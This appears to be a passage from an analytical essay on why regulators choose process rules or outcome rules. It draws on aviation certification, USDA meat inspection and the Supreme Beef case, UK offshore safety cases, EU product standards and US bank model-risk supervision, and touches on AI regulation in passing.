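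Computers have become much faster since then, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that developers could now simulate very extensive testing. The main remaining doubts were whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also denied that their argument implied a fixed numerical limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with people who cited their work to defend the aviation standard by arguing that if nobody could prove the billion-hour claim, certifying without proof must be right. They warned against retreating into compliance schemes that give people little reason to learn how to measure better.

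A regulator can also keep collecting evidence after release. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 per cent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. Safe flights under strict monitoring gradually lower that estimate. A regulator with good access to operating data could write an outcome rule that allows wider use only as the safe record grows.

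This reply works for the many risks where a tester can cheaply produce the dangerous situation and recognise a failure, or where early failures are small enough to learn from. It doesn't help much where the first failure could be the catastrophe and nobody knows how to simulate what leads up to it. Capacity therefore seems to matter most for risks in between, which only a skilled regulator can learn to test. For the hardest risks, hiring more experts would probably improve how a regulator reviews a firm's process sooner than it would make an outcome rule possible.

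### Different rules from the same regulator

If the nature of the risk determines the form of the rule, a single regulator should write different kinds of rules for different risks, even while its budget and staff stay the same. The FAA fits this prediction well. It has an outcome rule for evacuations, which a manufacturer can stage, and relies on a process standard for flight software. For certain brake failures, the circumstances vary too much to calculate a frequency, so the FAA limits the consequence instead. A single failure must not more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. For evacuation slides and emergency lighting, the FAA could not define scenarios from which to calculate a probability, so it requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

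The FAA might know more about brakes than about software, however, so a fairer test would compare two risks that the same specialists oversee. A bank supervisor's statisticians, for example, could check a forecast of daily trading losses against hundreds of results within a couple of years, but would need centuries to check a forecast of the worst loss in a thousand years. If the nature of the risk decides, they would set an accuracy standard for the daily forecast and a process rule for the other. The same split would appear at a medical regulator that oversees both a tumour detector and software whose uses keep changing, and at an AI regulator that oversees both hiring tools and catastrophic misuse. If the specialists wrote process rules for both risks in a pair, even though they could easily test one of them, the nature of the risk would not explain their choice.

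## The case that process rules need more skill, not less

The capacity view and the risk view differ on why regulators fail to test results, but in both, process rules are a fallback, assumed to take less skill to enforce than outcome rules. A third view is that process rules take more skill. An inspector can check a laboratory result by comparing two numbers, but to check a firm's hazard analysis, the inspector has to know what could go wrong in that particular plant, including whatever the firm left out. On this view, the hypothesis has the relationship backwards, and process rules suit the most skilled regulators.

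Coglianese and Lazer make much of this argument. They explain when a process rule is the best choice, then ask what a regulator must be able to do to make it work.

### Two decisions and two penalties

In their model, a firm under a process rule makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan, which costs *Cp*. It doesn't yet know what planning will reveal, so it bases this decision on *E(M)*, the payoff it expects from carrying out whatever it finds. Once it has a plan, it learns the actual payoff, *M*, which may be negative, and decides whether to carry out the plan.

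The regulator can influence these decisions with two penalties. *P1* is the penalty a firm expects if it doesn't plan, and *P2* is the penalty it expects if it plans but doesn't follow through. Both depend on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine. If the regulator cannot tell a real plan from a sham, *P1* is therefore close to zero for any firm that submits a sham, however large the fine in the statute.

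Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and a 90 per cent chance that it will reveal nothing worth doing. The expected saving, *E(M)*, is $100,000, and the firm will plan without any rule if planning costs less than that. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four scenarios by whether planning pays for the firm and whether carrying out the plan does.

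| Scenario | Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (*E(M)* > *Cp*) | Yes (*M* > 0) | Nothing |
| B | No (*E(M)* < *Cp*) | Yes (*M* > 0) | Planning |
| C | Yes (*E(M)* > *Cp*) | No (*M* < 0) | Carrying out the plan |
| D | No (*E(M)* < *Cp*) | No (*M* < 0) | Both |

Scenario A is the theory behind voluntary schemes, such as the European Commission's environmental management programme, in which firms look for waste because it costs them money. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is an example of scenario B. The regulator's job in that scenario is fairly easy, because it can check whether the firm hired trained people and made a serious effort to study its hazards, and leave the rest to the firm's own interests. Massachusetts also relies on some outside expertise, since a state-authorised planner must certify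 each plan.

In scenario C the firm has discovered something that would help the public but cost the firm money, so it has a reason to hide the discovery, and it may even avoid looking for such things. Suppose the firm in the example also sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a fix that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make it spend $2 million on this fix. *E(M)* then falls from $100,000 to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan at all.

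To deal with this, Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator needs to see enough of the planning to evaluate the data independently, have the technical capacity to judge whether the plan fits the data, and be able to check that the firm has carried the plan out. In scenario D, the regulator must also judge whether the firm did a proper analysis. Firms will carry out whichever plans are cheapest for them if the regulator can't evaluate planning, and will write good plans but leave the expensive parts undone if planning is all it can evaluate.

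Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. Their example is food safety, where contamination is hard to trace to one plant, so a plant may not bear the consequences of its mistakes. They also point out a problem with process rules in general, which is that a firm can most easily conceal the hazards that only it can spot.

### The invented example again

In the earlier example, the weak regulator did better with a process rule because firms that looked for hazards found 10 fixes that paid for themselves. This assumed that firms really looked.

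Suppose instead that a proper hazard analysis costs more than a firm expects to save from it, and that the regulator can't tell a real analysis from a template with the firm's name filled in. Every firm submits the template, nobody finds the 10 fixes, and all 30 unsafe products reach the public, so the weak outcome test now does better.

| Rule | What the regulator can do | Unsafe products reaching the public |
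|---|---|---|
| Process | Check that a plan exists | 30 |
| Outcome | Catch 1 unsafe product in 10 | 27 |
| Process | Make firms plan properly | 20 |
| Process | Also catch more than 1 in 5 of the hazards that firms leave unfixed | 0 |

The costs and fine in the last row are the same as before, so the threshold is again 1 in 5, not counting the cost of the planning itself.

The gap between 30 and 27 is small, and the assumption that every firm cheats is harsh. If more than three firms in ten planned honestly, the process rule would again do better than the weak test. But the example shows what the two views disagree about. Both kinds of rule can bring the number to zero, so the better choice depends on whether it is cheaper for a regulator to get good at testing products or at finding holes in plans.

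### Meat inspectors and hazard plans

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 meat and poultry rule follows a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant that cooks ham might list surviving bacteria as a hazard and the oven as the point where it can control them. It would then set a minimum temperature, how often to check it, and what to do with a batch that falls short. An inspector can easily see whether the temperature log is complete, but it takes a microbiologist to judge whether that temperature kills the bacteria in a ham of that size.

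Most of the department's inspectors had learned to judge carcasses by sight, touch and smell, and about 3,400 of the 7,500 still did so after the new rule took effect. The other 4,100 oversaw HACCP at about 5,000 plants. *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a General Accounting Office audit for the US Senate, found that the department didn't expect its inspectors to assess whether plants' HACCP plans were scientifically sound, because they lacked the expertise. A union official quoted by the campaign group Public Citizen said the agency had told inspectors that evaluating company plans was not the government's role.

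Inspectors often missed simpler problems too. The department's own reviewers sampled plants at random in three districts and found that inspectors at about 91 per cent of them had failed to record basic deficiencies, such as a hazard analysis without supporting documents. Inspectors at 55 per cent of all plants recorded no HACCP violation in fiscal year 2001, which surprised the department's officials when GAO showed them the figures.

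Teams with more expertise reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. They had chosen plants with signs of serious trouble, so the result is weak evidence about the average plant. But 15 of the 47 had left the pathogen that prompted the review off their lists of likely hazards.

The department had picked 31 of these plants because they had failed its *Salmonella* test twice in a row. Inspectors took one sample a day until they had a full set, which ranged from 51 samples for broiler chickens to 82 for steers and heifers. To pass, a plant could have *Salmonella* on no more than 1 per cent of the steer carcasses in a set. An agency whose inspectors could not judge a plan could therefore still run an outcome test, and the test led it to plants with bad plans. This is good evidence that process rules need more skill than outcome rules, because it compares the two at the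 same agency and for the same hazard.

The *Salmonella* test also required expertise to choose the limits and sample sizes, but a few scientists in one office can do that for the whole country. A process rule needs someone to judge the plan at every plant, and to judge it again when the plant changes how it works. However, the test covered one pathogen, while a HACCP plan is supposed to cover every likely biological, chemical and physical hazard. Failed tests also didn't bring quick results. Plants that failed twice took an average of 20 months from the first failure to pass a third set of tests, and a court had by then ruled against the limits.

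In October 2001 the department introduced consumer safety officers with training in microbiology, epidemiology and statistics. In one district they reviewed plans at 59 plants, starting with those that showed signs of problems. The department suspended three of these plants, warned 17 that it intended to act, and told 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days. The wording of the rule had not changed, but these plants now needed more than documentation to comply with it.

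The department had only 32 such officers by May 2002, and an official estimated that it might need 500. One district had two officers for more than 500 plants and expected them to take at least four years to read every plan. Congress had turned down a request for money to hire these officers in fiscal year 2000.

So the department wrote a demanding process rule several years before it had people who could enforce it. This supports the claim that process rules need skill, but counts against the prediction that unskilled regulators will avoid them. Coglianese and Lazer found a similar mismatch at the FDA, which inspected fish processors only once a year and usually looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only review the paperwork.

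### Safety cases for offshore oil

Britain took a more expensive approach after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended requiring the operator of every offshore installation to prepare a "safety case", a form of argument that some people now propose for AI. The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and set up an adequate system for managing them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, must then accept or refuse the case.

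Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* why acceptance mattered. Operators of chemical plants on land only had to give HSE certain information, but the new rules required offshore operators to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would be inconsistent for HSE to require this and then not decide whether they had succeeded.

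That decision is difficult. An operator must reduce risks to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable", so it can refuse a safety measure only if the cost is out of proportion to the risk. An assessor who disagrees needs an independent view of the cost and the risk. Operators can support their case with numerical estimates of risk, but Barrell warned that these estimates could not replace sound engineering judgement.

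The government planned to raise the annual budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The new division had about 100 staff when it started in April 1991 and 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors. It aimed for about 400 staff by April 1994. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* gives an idea of the skills involved, listing 16 guides and templates for assessors in fields including well engineering, corrosion, diving and human factors.

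The government accepted Cullen's recommendations in November 1990, before it had hired most of these experts. Britain hired them because it had chosen a process rule that needed them, so the case doesn't show that expert regulators prefer process rules, though it does show roughly what a regulator has to spend to judge what firms submit. Even with that spending, safety may not keep improving. HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* (2025) reports that HSE began a programme of inspections in 2022 after noticing that the industry's safety record had stagnated.

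### Whether process rules work without judgement

If the reversed view is right, process rules should achieve little where inspectors only check that a plan exists, and more where they judge its quality. California offers a nearly direct test of this. The state requires employers to have an injury and illness prevention programme. In its inspection policy, Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, tells inspectors to evaluate at every inspection whether the programme is effective, partly by interviewing employees.

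Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that inspectors often didn't do this. John Mendeloff, who led the study, said in EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* that inspectors often looked no further than the employer's written document. He thought this was the main reason for the programme's limited impact. The most common violation was having no written programme at all, according to a presentation published by ASSP, a society of safety professionals.

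Some inspectors looked further and cited employers for specific failings. Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* reports that injury rates at these businesses fell by at least 20 per cent over the next two years, but that such violations came up in only 5 per cent of inspections. But inspectors may have looked harder at businesses that had just had an unusually bad year, where injuries might have fallen anyway.

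Pennsylvania has a programme that certifies workplace safety committees. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at others. Among participants, though, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied poorly. That could mean that functioning committees prevent injuries, or that well-run firms are better at both running committees and preventing injuries.

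Pollution planning fits the model's prediction for scenario B, where planning reveals fixes that are in the firm's own interest, although it can look like a counterexample at first. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found that factories in the 14 states with planning rules had a larger fall in toxic releases and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. In Massachusetts, at least, firms did not have to carry out their plans. Scenario B might also explain why the effect faded, if firms used up the cheap fixes in the first few years.

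In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) studied a looser group of state programmes that included technical advice, grants, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Using data from nearly 6,500 factories, they estimated that the programmes cut toxic releases by 11 to 15 per cent. The fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This suggests that paperwork duties may work best where the regulator could have measured the outcome anyway, although the programmes studied were not planning rules.

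The evidence on HACCP is mixed. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that the FDA's HACCP rule for fruit juice prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. A critic in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that the real solution for juice was pasteurisation. If so, a design rule requiring pasteurisation might have achieved much the same.

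The Department of Agriculture found that *Salmonella* in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after HACCP began. Coglianese and Lazer caution that this comparison doesn't control for other causes. Experts had read hardly any of the plants' plans when the fall came. Either plants improved without anyone judging their plans, which would weaken the view that process rules need more skill, or the *Salmonella* tests that came with the rule caused much of the fall.

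Plans that a regulator doesn't judge can also change what it expects. *Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how American employers responded to civil rights laws that left it unclear what fair treatment required. Employers set up anti-discrimination policies, offices and complaint procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of compliance without looking closely at whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Similarly, a regulator without its own idea of a good hazard analysis could learn what one looks like from the firms it is supposed to check.

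### Where the two views can both be right

Distinguishing documentation rules from process rules that someone judges resolves much of the disagreement. The capacity view is right that a regulator that can neither test products nor assess plans can still require a plan and ask to see it. But judging plans as HSE's assessors do takes a large expert staff. If capacity were a single scale, process rules might therefore appear at both ends, with documentation rules at the bottom, judged rules at the top and outcome rules in between.

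Technical capacity is probably a set of different abilities rather than a single scale. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that process rules need "a very different profile of governmental capacities" from other rules, which is a weaker claim than saying they always need more capacity. The Department of Agriculture could test meat but not judge plans, while another agency might have experienced engineers who can find the flaws in a plan but no laboratory.

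A regulator could also let third-party auditors judge the plans. But an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, so the regulator would need enough skill to notice when the auditor had missed something.

Under the capacity view, a regulator that becomes more skilled would replace its process rule with an outcome rule. Under the reversed view, it would keep the process rule but enforce it differently, by asking for more of the underlying data, rejecting more plans and ordering firms to deal with hazards they left out. A researcher would have to look for this change in enforcement records, because the text of the rule could stay the same. If the reversed view is right, a bank supervisor with many statisticians should send back more bank models than one with few, and an AI agency that hires specialists should start finding fault with safety plans it used to accept.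 The reversed view is wrong if expert agencies accept nearly everything while agencies with few experts regularly reject plans for sound technical reasons.

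## The case that law and politics decide

On a fourth view, statutes, court rulings, lobbying and officials' fear of blame determine the form of a rule, and the regulator then builds whatever capacity that form requires. A regulator that can measure a harm may still lack the legal power to write a rule about it. In 2001, for example, a court ruled against the US Department of Agriculture's *Salmonella* limits even though the department could test for the bacteria.

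### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors ran a meat-grinding plant in Texas. Under the department's 1996 rule, no more than 7.5 per cent of samples from a ground beef plant could contain *Salmonella*. A plant that failed three sets of tests in a row would lose its federal inspectors, and it could not legally sell meat without their stamp. Supreme failed the first set with 47 per cent of its samples testing positive, and the second with 20.8 per cent. When the plant was about to fail a third time, the department prepared to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme sued.

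The Federal Meat Inspection Act lets the department reject meat that a plant has kept in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2001) gave two reasons why the department's *Salmonella* limit did not fit these words. First, "rendered" means that the harm has to arise in the plant, and the department did not dispute Supreme's claim that it had bought beef trimmings that were already contaminated. Second, the Act did not treat *Salmonella* as making raw meat injurious, because ordinary cooking kills it and, as a court had said in 1974, "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid".

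Higginbotham wrote that the court did not question the department's expertise. He also saw no conflict with a 1977 decision that upheld, under identical wording in another statute, an FDA rule requiring processors to heat smoked fish. That rule prescribed what happened inside the plant. The wording therefore allowed a regulator to tell firms how to process food, but not to set a limit when meeting it depended partly on what their suppliers delivered. The department kept its laboratories and its requirement for hazard plans but, CIDRAP News reported in *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), lost the authority to shut a plant for exceeding the limit.

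So technical capacity is not enough to keep an outcome rule in force. But capacity may still have influenced the department, which set the limit on something it knew how to test.

A better test might also have helped in court. The department sampled only finished meat, so it could not tell how much contamination a plant had added. Also sampling the meat on arrival would have solved that problem, but it would not have answered the point about cooking. To do that, the department would have had to show that *Salmonella* tended to occur with bacteria that the Act did count as harmful, such as dangerous strains of *E. coli*. It never claimed this, and Higginbotham speculated that the claim could have backfired by making all meat with *Salmonella* illegal to sell.

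Sometimes a statute specifies the form a rule must take. In 1990, six years after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to develop management practices for firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. OSHA had to write a process rule, whatever its technical capacity. But Coglianese and Lazer note that OSHA had announced the same year that it was considering a rule of this kind, so Congress may have been adopting the agency's own idea.

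### Europe's product-safety model

European law sets the form of the rules for many kinds of product at once. Lawmakers used to write detailed technical requirements into each directive, which was slow, partly because every member state had to agree. The Council of Ministers limited directives to "essential safety requirements" in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach*. Private standards bodies, now CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, fill in the detail.

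For example, the law might require that a toy not endanger children who use it in a foreseeable way, while a standard specifies how to test whether a part is small enough to choke on. If a maker follows the standard, authorities presume that the toy meets the legal requirement the standard covers. A maker may use another method, but it then loses that presumption and has to prove that the toy is safe. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards for Safety* describes this proof as so burdensome that voluntary standards can become mandatory in practice.

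According to SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, a guide to the European system, essential requirements should preferably concern performance or function, so the model was not meant to produce process rules. But an inspector cannot measure a requirement such as "must not endanger children", so the law also tells the maker how to reach and defend its own conclusion about whether the product complies. The maker has to analyse the risks, compile a technical file, follow a set procedure for checking the product, and sign a declaration that it complies. For many riskier products, a third-party auditor called a notified body must also examine the design or the maker's quality system.

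These process duties apply whether or not anyone has a good test for the hazard. They are the same in all 27 member states, although the national authorities that enforce them differ in staff and laboratories. If each authority's capacity decided the form of the rule, a manufacturer would face different kinds of rule in different countries. The EU AI Act uses the same model, so its process duties are weak evidence of what AI regulators can measure.

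Capacity still matters in one respect, because the standards bodies supply technical detail that lawmakers struggled to produce. When a standard includes a good test, the maker must in effect meet an outcome rule within a process rule. The maker has only the vague requirement and the process duties to follow if the standard is late.

Standards are often late. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists among the current system's problems that it adapts poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. The Commission's proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", which KAN's *Standardisation in the context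 of European policy objectives* describes as legal acts that replace missing or unsatisfactory standards. If the Commission wrote many of these, its own technical skill would probably start to affect the form of European rules.

### How legislatures treat weak agencies

Political scientists have studied how much a legislature asks of an agency. Most of their models assumed that an agency can achieve whatever result it intends. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, asked what happens when an agency often cannot. Their related chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, sets out the mechanism.

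In the chapter's model, a law sets a range of permitted outcomes. The agency aims at some outcome but misses by a random amount, up to Ω in either direction, so a large Ω means low capacity. The agency also has a favourite outcome, which may lie outside the range. Its overseers see only the resulting outcome, and they punish the agency if they catch it outside the range. Let π be the size of the punishment times the chance that they catch it, and let θ be twice the chance that the agency's action settles the matter without the president, the legislature or a court stepping in. As long as π is fairly small, a law can move the agency's aim at most π/(θΩ) from its favourite outcome.

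Suppose π/θ is 4, on some scale of strictness. A law can then move an agency's aim by 1 point if the agency misses by up to 4 points, but by only half a point if it misses by up to 8. When an accurate agency moves its aim a little towards the permitted range, it becomes much less likely to land outside that range. The same move hardly changes the odds for an erratic agency, so it has little reason to aim for anything other than what it wants.

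Legislators who foresee this may pass no law, since a programme full of errors is worth less to everyone, or they may write a looser law because the agency would ignore a strict one. Huber and McCarty expect statutes to become more detailed as capacity improves. They also argue in the 2004 article that politicians with weak agencies are stuck with them, because they have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts.

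The model covers what a legislature asks of an agency, and an agency given a loose statute could write any kind of rule for firms. Huber and McCarty don't draw this inference, but their model suggests one way process rules could arise. A legislature that doubts an agency can meet a numerical target may tell it to make firms manage their risks and leave the rest open.

Legislators may also lack technical expertise. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, compare how politicians control agencies with how agencies control firms. They argue that checking the calculations behind a rule typically takes more expertise than evaluating how the agency wrote it. If so, legislators who don't trust their own technical judgement might prefer procedural requirements, both for agencies and for the firms those agencies oversee.

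### What firms want and what officials fear

Firms may prefer a process rule because it lets them choose their own fixes. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find rules reasonable if their own organisation wrote them. A plan can also help a firm defend itself in court, as anti-discrimination policies did for the employers in Edelman's study.

Other firms have reason to oppose process rules. Analysing hazards and keeping records cost money, and a plant with ten workers may need much the same analysis as one with a thousand. A plan can also hurt a firm in court if it shows that the firm knew about a hazard and did nothing about it.

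Meat industry trade groups directed their public objections at the limit. Animal People's *USDA can't close dirty meatpackers, court rules*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the National Meat Association had fought the *Salmonella* standard since the department introduced it. The association's spokesman said the bacteria came from slaughterhouses and a grinder could do nothing to remove them. After Supreme won in the lower court in 2000, an official at a food processors' association told Just Food that the ruling did not threaten progress on hazard plans. Secretary of Agriculture Glickman (2000) said in *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision* that virtually all plants had met the standard, and he accused some in the industry of using the case to avoid producing safe food. If he was right about the plants, the National Meat Association may have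 cared more about the department's power to close them than about the cost of meeting the limit.

However, the effects of lobbying and capacity are hard to separate. A firm has more reason to lobby for a process rule if it expects nobody to read the plan the rule requires, so a weak regulator may end up with documentation rules because firms lobbied for them.

An official who fears blame may prefer process rules however good the agency's laboratory is. If a product passes the agency's test and then kills people, critics can blame the test. If the agency had required a plan instead, it could blame the firm for planning badly. Evidence of this motive is hard to find because nobody gives it as the official reason for a rule. After a disaster, fear of blame could instead lead officials to set a hard limit, because the public may demand one.

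### Which came first

Even a perfect correlation between regulators' technical skill and their use of outcome rules would not prove that skill caused the choice, because the law can also lead an agency to acquire skill. A law that requires an agency to test products gives it a reason to hire testers and a good argument for a bigger budget. Process rules can have the same effect, as they did with Britain's offshore safety cases.

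Ting (2011), in *Organizational Capacity*, offers a theory of why a legislature might grant an agency powers before the agency has the capacity to use them. He treats capacity as an investment that the agency is better placed than the legislature to make. When an investment can't be reserved for one policy, as with a general-purpose laboratory, the legislature may hand over authority to encourage the agency to invest.

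To tell the two directions apart, a researcher would need to know when the agency could first measure the harm, when drafting of the rule began, and when the agency hired people to enforce it. If capacity came first, the agency should have had a working test before drafting began, preferably one developed for an unrelated reason such as research. If the law came first, hiring should have started after it passed, and the agency's budget requests should cite the new duty.

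The 1996 meat rule seems to show both patterns, with technical capacity coming before the outcome part and after the process part. The department based its *Salmonella* limits on its own calculation of how common the bacterium was nationally, so it could measure the harm before it set the limits. But it did not introduce the officers who could judge hazard plans until 2001.

The order of dates can still be misleading. If an agency hires people because it expects a law to pass, its capacity grows before the law passes even though the law is the reason for the hiring. Unexpected changes are better evidence. A surprise court ruling changes what an agency may do while its staff and tools stay the same, and a government-wide hiring freeze limits its staff while its legal powers stay roughly the same.

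### Whether lawmakers anticipate capacity

Supporters of the capacity view can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that legislators consider what an agency can do before they give it powers. If so, a statute that requires management plans may reflect a judgement that the agency could not enforce anything else. Huber and McCarty build this foresight into their model, and Ting argues that strategic legislators must consider capacity.

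Huber and McCarty also offer some historical evidence. In 1883 Congress began to replace political appointees in the federal workforce with people hired on merit. In the decade before, each two-year Congress averaged about 240 changes to the US Code, the collected federal statutes. The figure rose to around 340 in the following decade and eventually exceeded 1,300, as merit rules spread to 80 per cent of the workforce. They warn that this is not hard evidence that merit hiring caused the increase. The rules covered only 20 per cent of the workforce after ten years, so they probably don't explain much of the first rise. The figures also measure how much Congress legislated, not whether it preferred process or outcome rules.

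*Delegating for Trust* argues that Congress may give agencies power because it wants the credibility that comes from their open, reasoned procedures, and that expertise often doesn't explain the decision.

The reply works best when a legislature writes a new statute for an agency it knows well, and it works badly for old statutes. The words that defeated the *Salmonella* limits were already law in 1974, more than 20 years before the department wrote the limits, so Congress could hardly have chosen them with the department's 1996 laboratories in mind. The reply also explains little about a model that European lawmakers adopted in 1985 and have since applied to very different products.

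If law and politics decide, the form of a rule should change after elections and court rulings even when the regulator's staff, tools, money and access to information do not. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. American agencies, whatever their technical skill, should since have become warier of any form of rule that their statutes do not clearly authorise. The Federal Reserve's changes to its oversight of banks in 2025 and 2026 offer a narrower test, provided one also checks whether its staff changed at the time. The view would be hard to defend if a regulator switched from process to outcome rules soon after it learned to test for the harm, while its statute and political masters stayed the same.

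## Whether bank model risk rules followed supervisors' capacity

US bank supervisors have written both process rules and outcome rules for the same banks, and in 2025 and 2026 they loosened the process rules while planning to cut staff. Their record is therefore a useful test of all four explanations. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value complicated securities and estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. Three federal agencies examine the banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

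### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Fed number, SR 11-7, was the main document on bank models for 15 years. It covers "model risk", the harm that follows when a bank bases decisions on a wrong model or misuses a correct one. The FDIC adopted the same guidance in 2017.

The central idea is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who can find a bank model's limits and get the model changed. They need a reason to be critical, the technical skill to do it, and enough standing in the bank that managers act on what they find.

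Under SR 11-7, a bank that builds a model to predict which mortgage borrowers will default should have people with no stake in the result validate it before the bank relies on it. Validators would question the theory and data, check whether small changes to the inputs cause large changes in the predictions, and compare the results with those of another model. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits. The bank should also document the model's design, data and tests, compare predicted with actual defaults, and review the model at least once a year. AnalystPrep's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a set of study notes for risk managers, adds that banks should keep a complete inventory of their models.

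Judged by what a bank had to show, SR 11-7 was a process rule. Some of the guidance concerned results, since a bank was supposed to redevelop a model whose forecast errors repeatedly exceeded an acceptable level. But the guidance set no maximum error, so the bank largely decided what was acceptable.

It also put much of the necessary skill inside the bank. A bank examiner could look at how well the bank's own validators did their job, whereas Britain's offshore assessors have to judge an oil platform's hazards themselves. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking at the documentation, the problems validators raised and what managers did about them. One good sign was a record of models the bank had changed because of validation. An examiner with modest statistical training can ask for that record and be suspicious if it is empty.

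When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many of these criticisms concerned models, or how many rested on statistical arguments rather than missing paperwork.

There is some indirect evidence of a drift towards paperwork. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC had to clarify that small banks need not validate their models every year, and that examiners would not criticise them solely for how often they did so. SR 11-7 called for a yearly review, which could be much lighter than a full validation. Some examiners or banks had apparently turned this into a yearly validation, and the date of the last validation is very easy to check. However, the OCC was already loosening its oversight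 by then and had some reason to describe the old practice unfavourably.

### Counting the bad days

Supervisors test banks' models of trading losses by their results. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group that writes common standards for banks, published a back-test, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. The US agencies put this test into their capital rules.

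Each day the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If its model is accurate, two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year should be worse than forecast. The supervisor counts these days, and the count determines a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

| Days worse than forecast, out of 250 | Basel zone | Multiplier | Chance if the bank model is accurate | Chance if bad days are twice as common as forecast |
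|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

Suppose a bank forecasts a loss of $10 million and loses more than that on seven days. The multiplier then rises from 3 to 3.65, which increases the capital calculated from the bank's forecast by about 22 per cent. The supervisor can reach this result without reading any documentation.

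The test is fairly weak. As the last column shows, a bank model that understates the frequency of bad days by half still has a 44 per cent chance of landing in the green zone. The test also ignores the size of losses, so a loss of $11 million counts the same as one of $500 million. SR 11-7 partly made up for this by telling banks to look for clusters of bad days and to check their forecasts at other probabilities.

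As with the *Salmonella* limits for meat, experts had to choose the zones, but a supervisor needs little more than honest data and the ability to count to apply them. Even a supervisor with little technical capacity could therefore enforce this outcome rule.

### The Fed's stress tests

The Fed's stress tests take far more work. They estimate whether a large bank would still have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, after a severe recession. The Fed designs a hypothetical recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices and other economic measures. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans and trading positions, then uses its own models to project the bank's losses and income.

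Suppose a bank has capital worth 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and the Fed projects that this would fall to 8.5 per cent at the worst point of an imaginary recession. The drop of 3.5 percentage points, plus an allowance for dividends, sets how much capital the bank must hold above the ordinary minimum of 4.5 per cent. The bank can choose whether to shrink the drop by making safer loans or selling risky assets. This is an outcome rule that uses the calculated loss as its proxy.

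A supervisor without economists, computers and loan-level data couldn't run such a test, which supports the capacity view. The order of events supports it less. The Fed ran the first test in 2009 without being told to, but it started from the banks' own loss estimates, which its staff challenged and adjusted. It built most of its own models, and much of its capacity, in the years after Congress ordered yearly tests in 2010.

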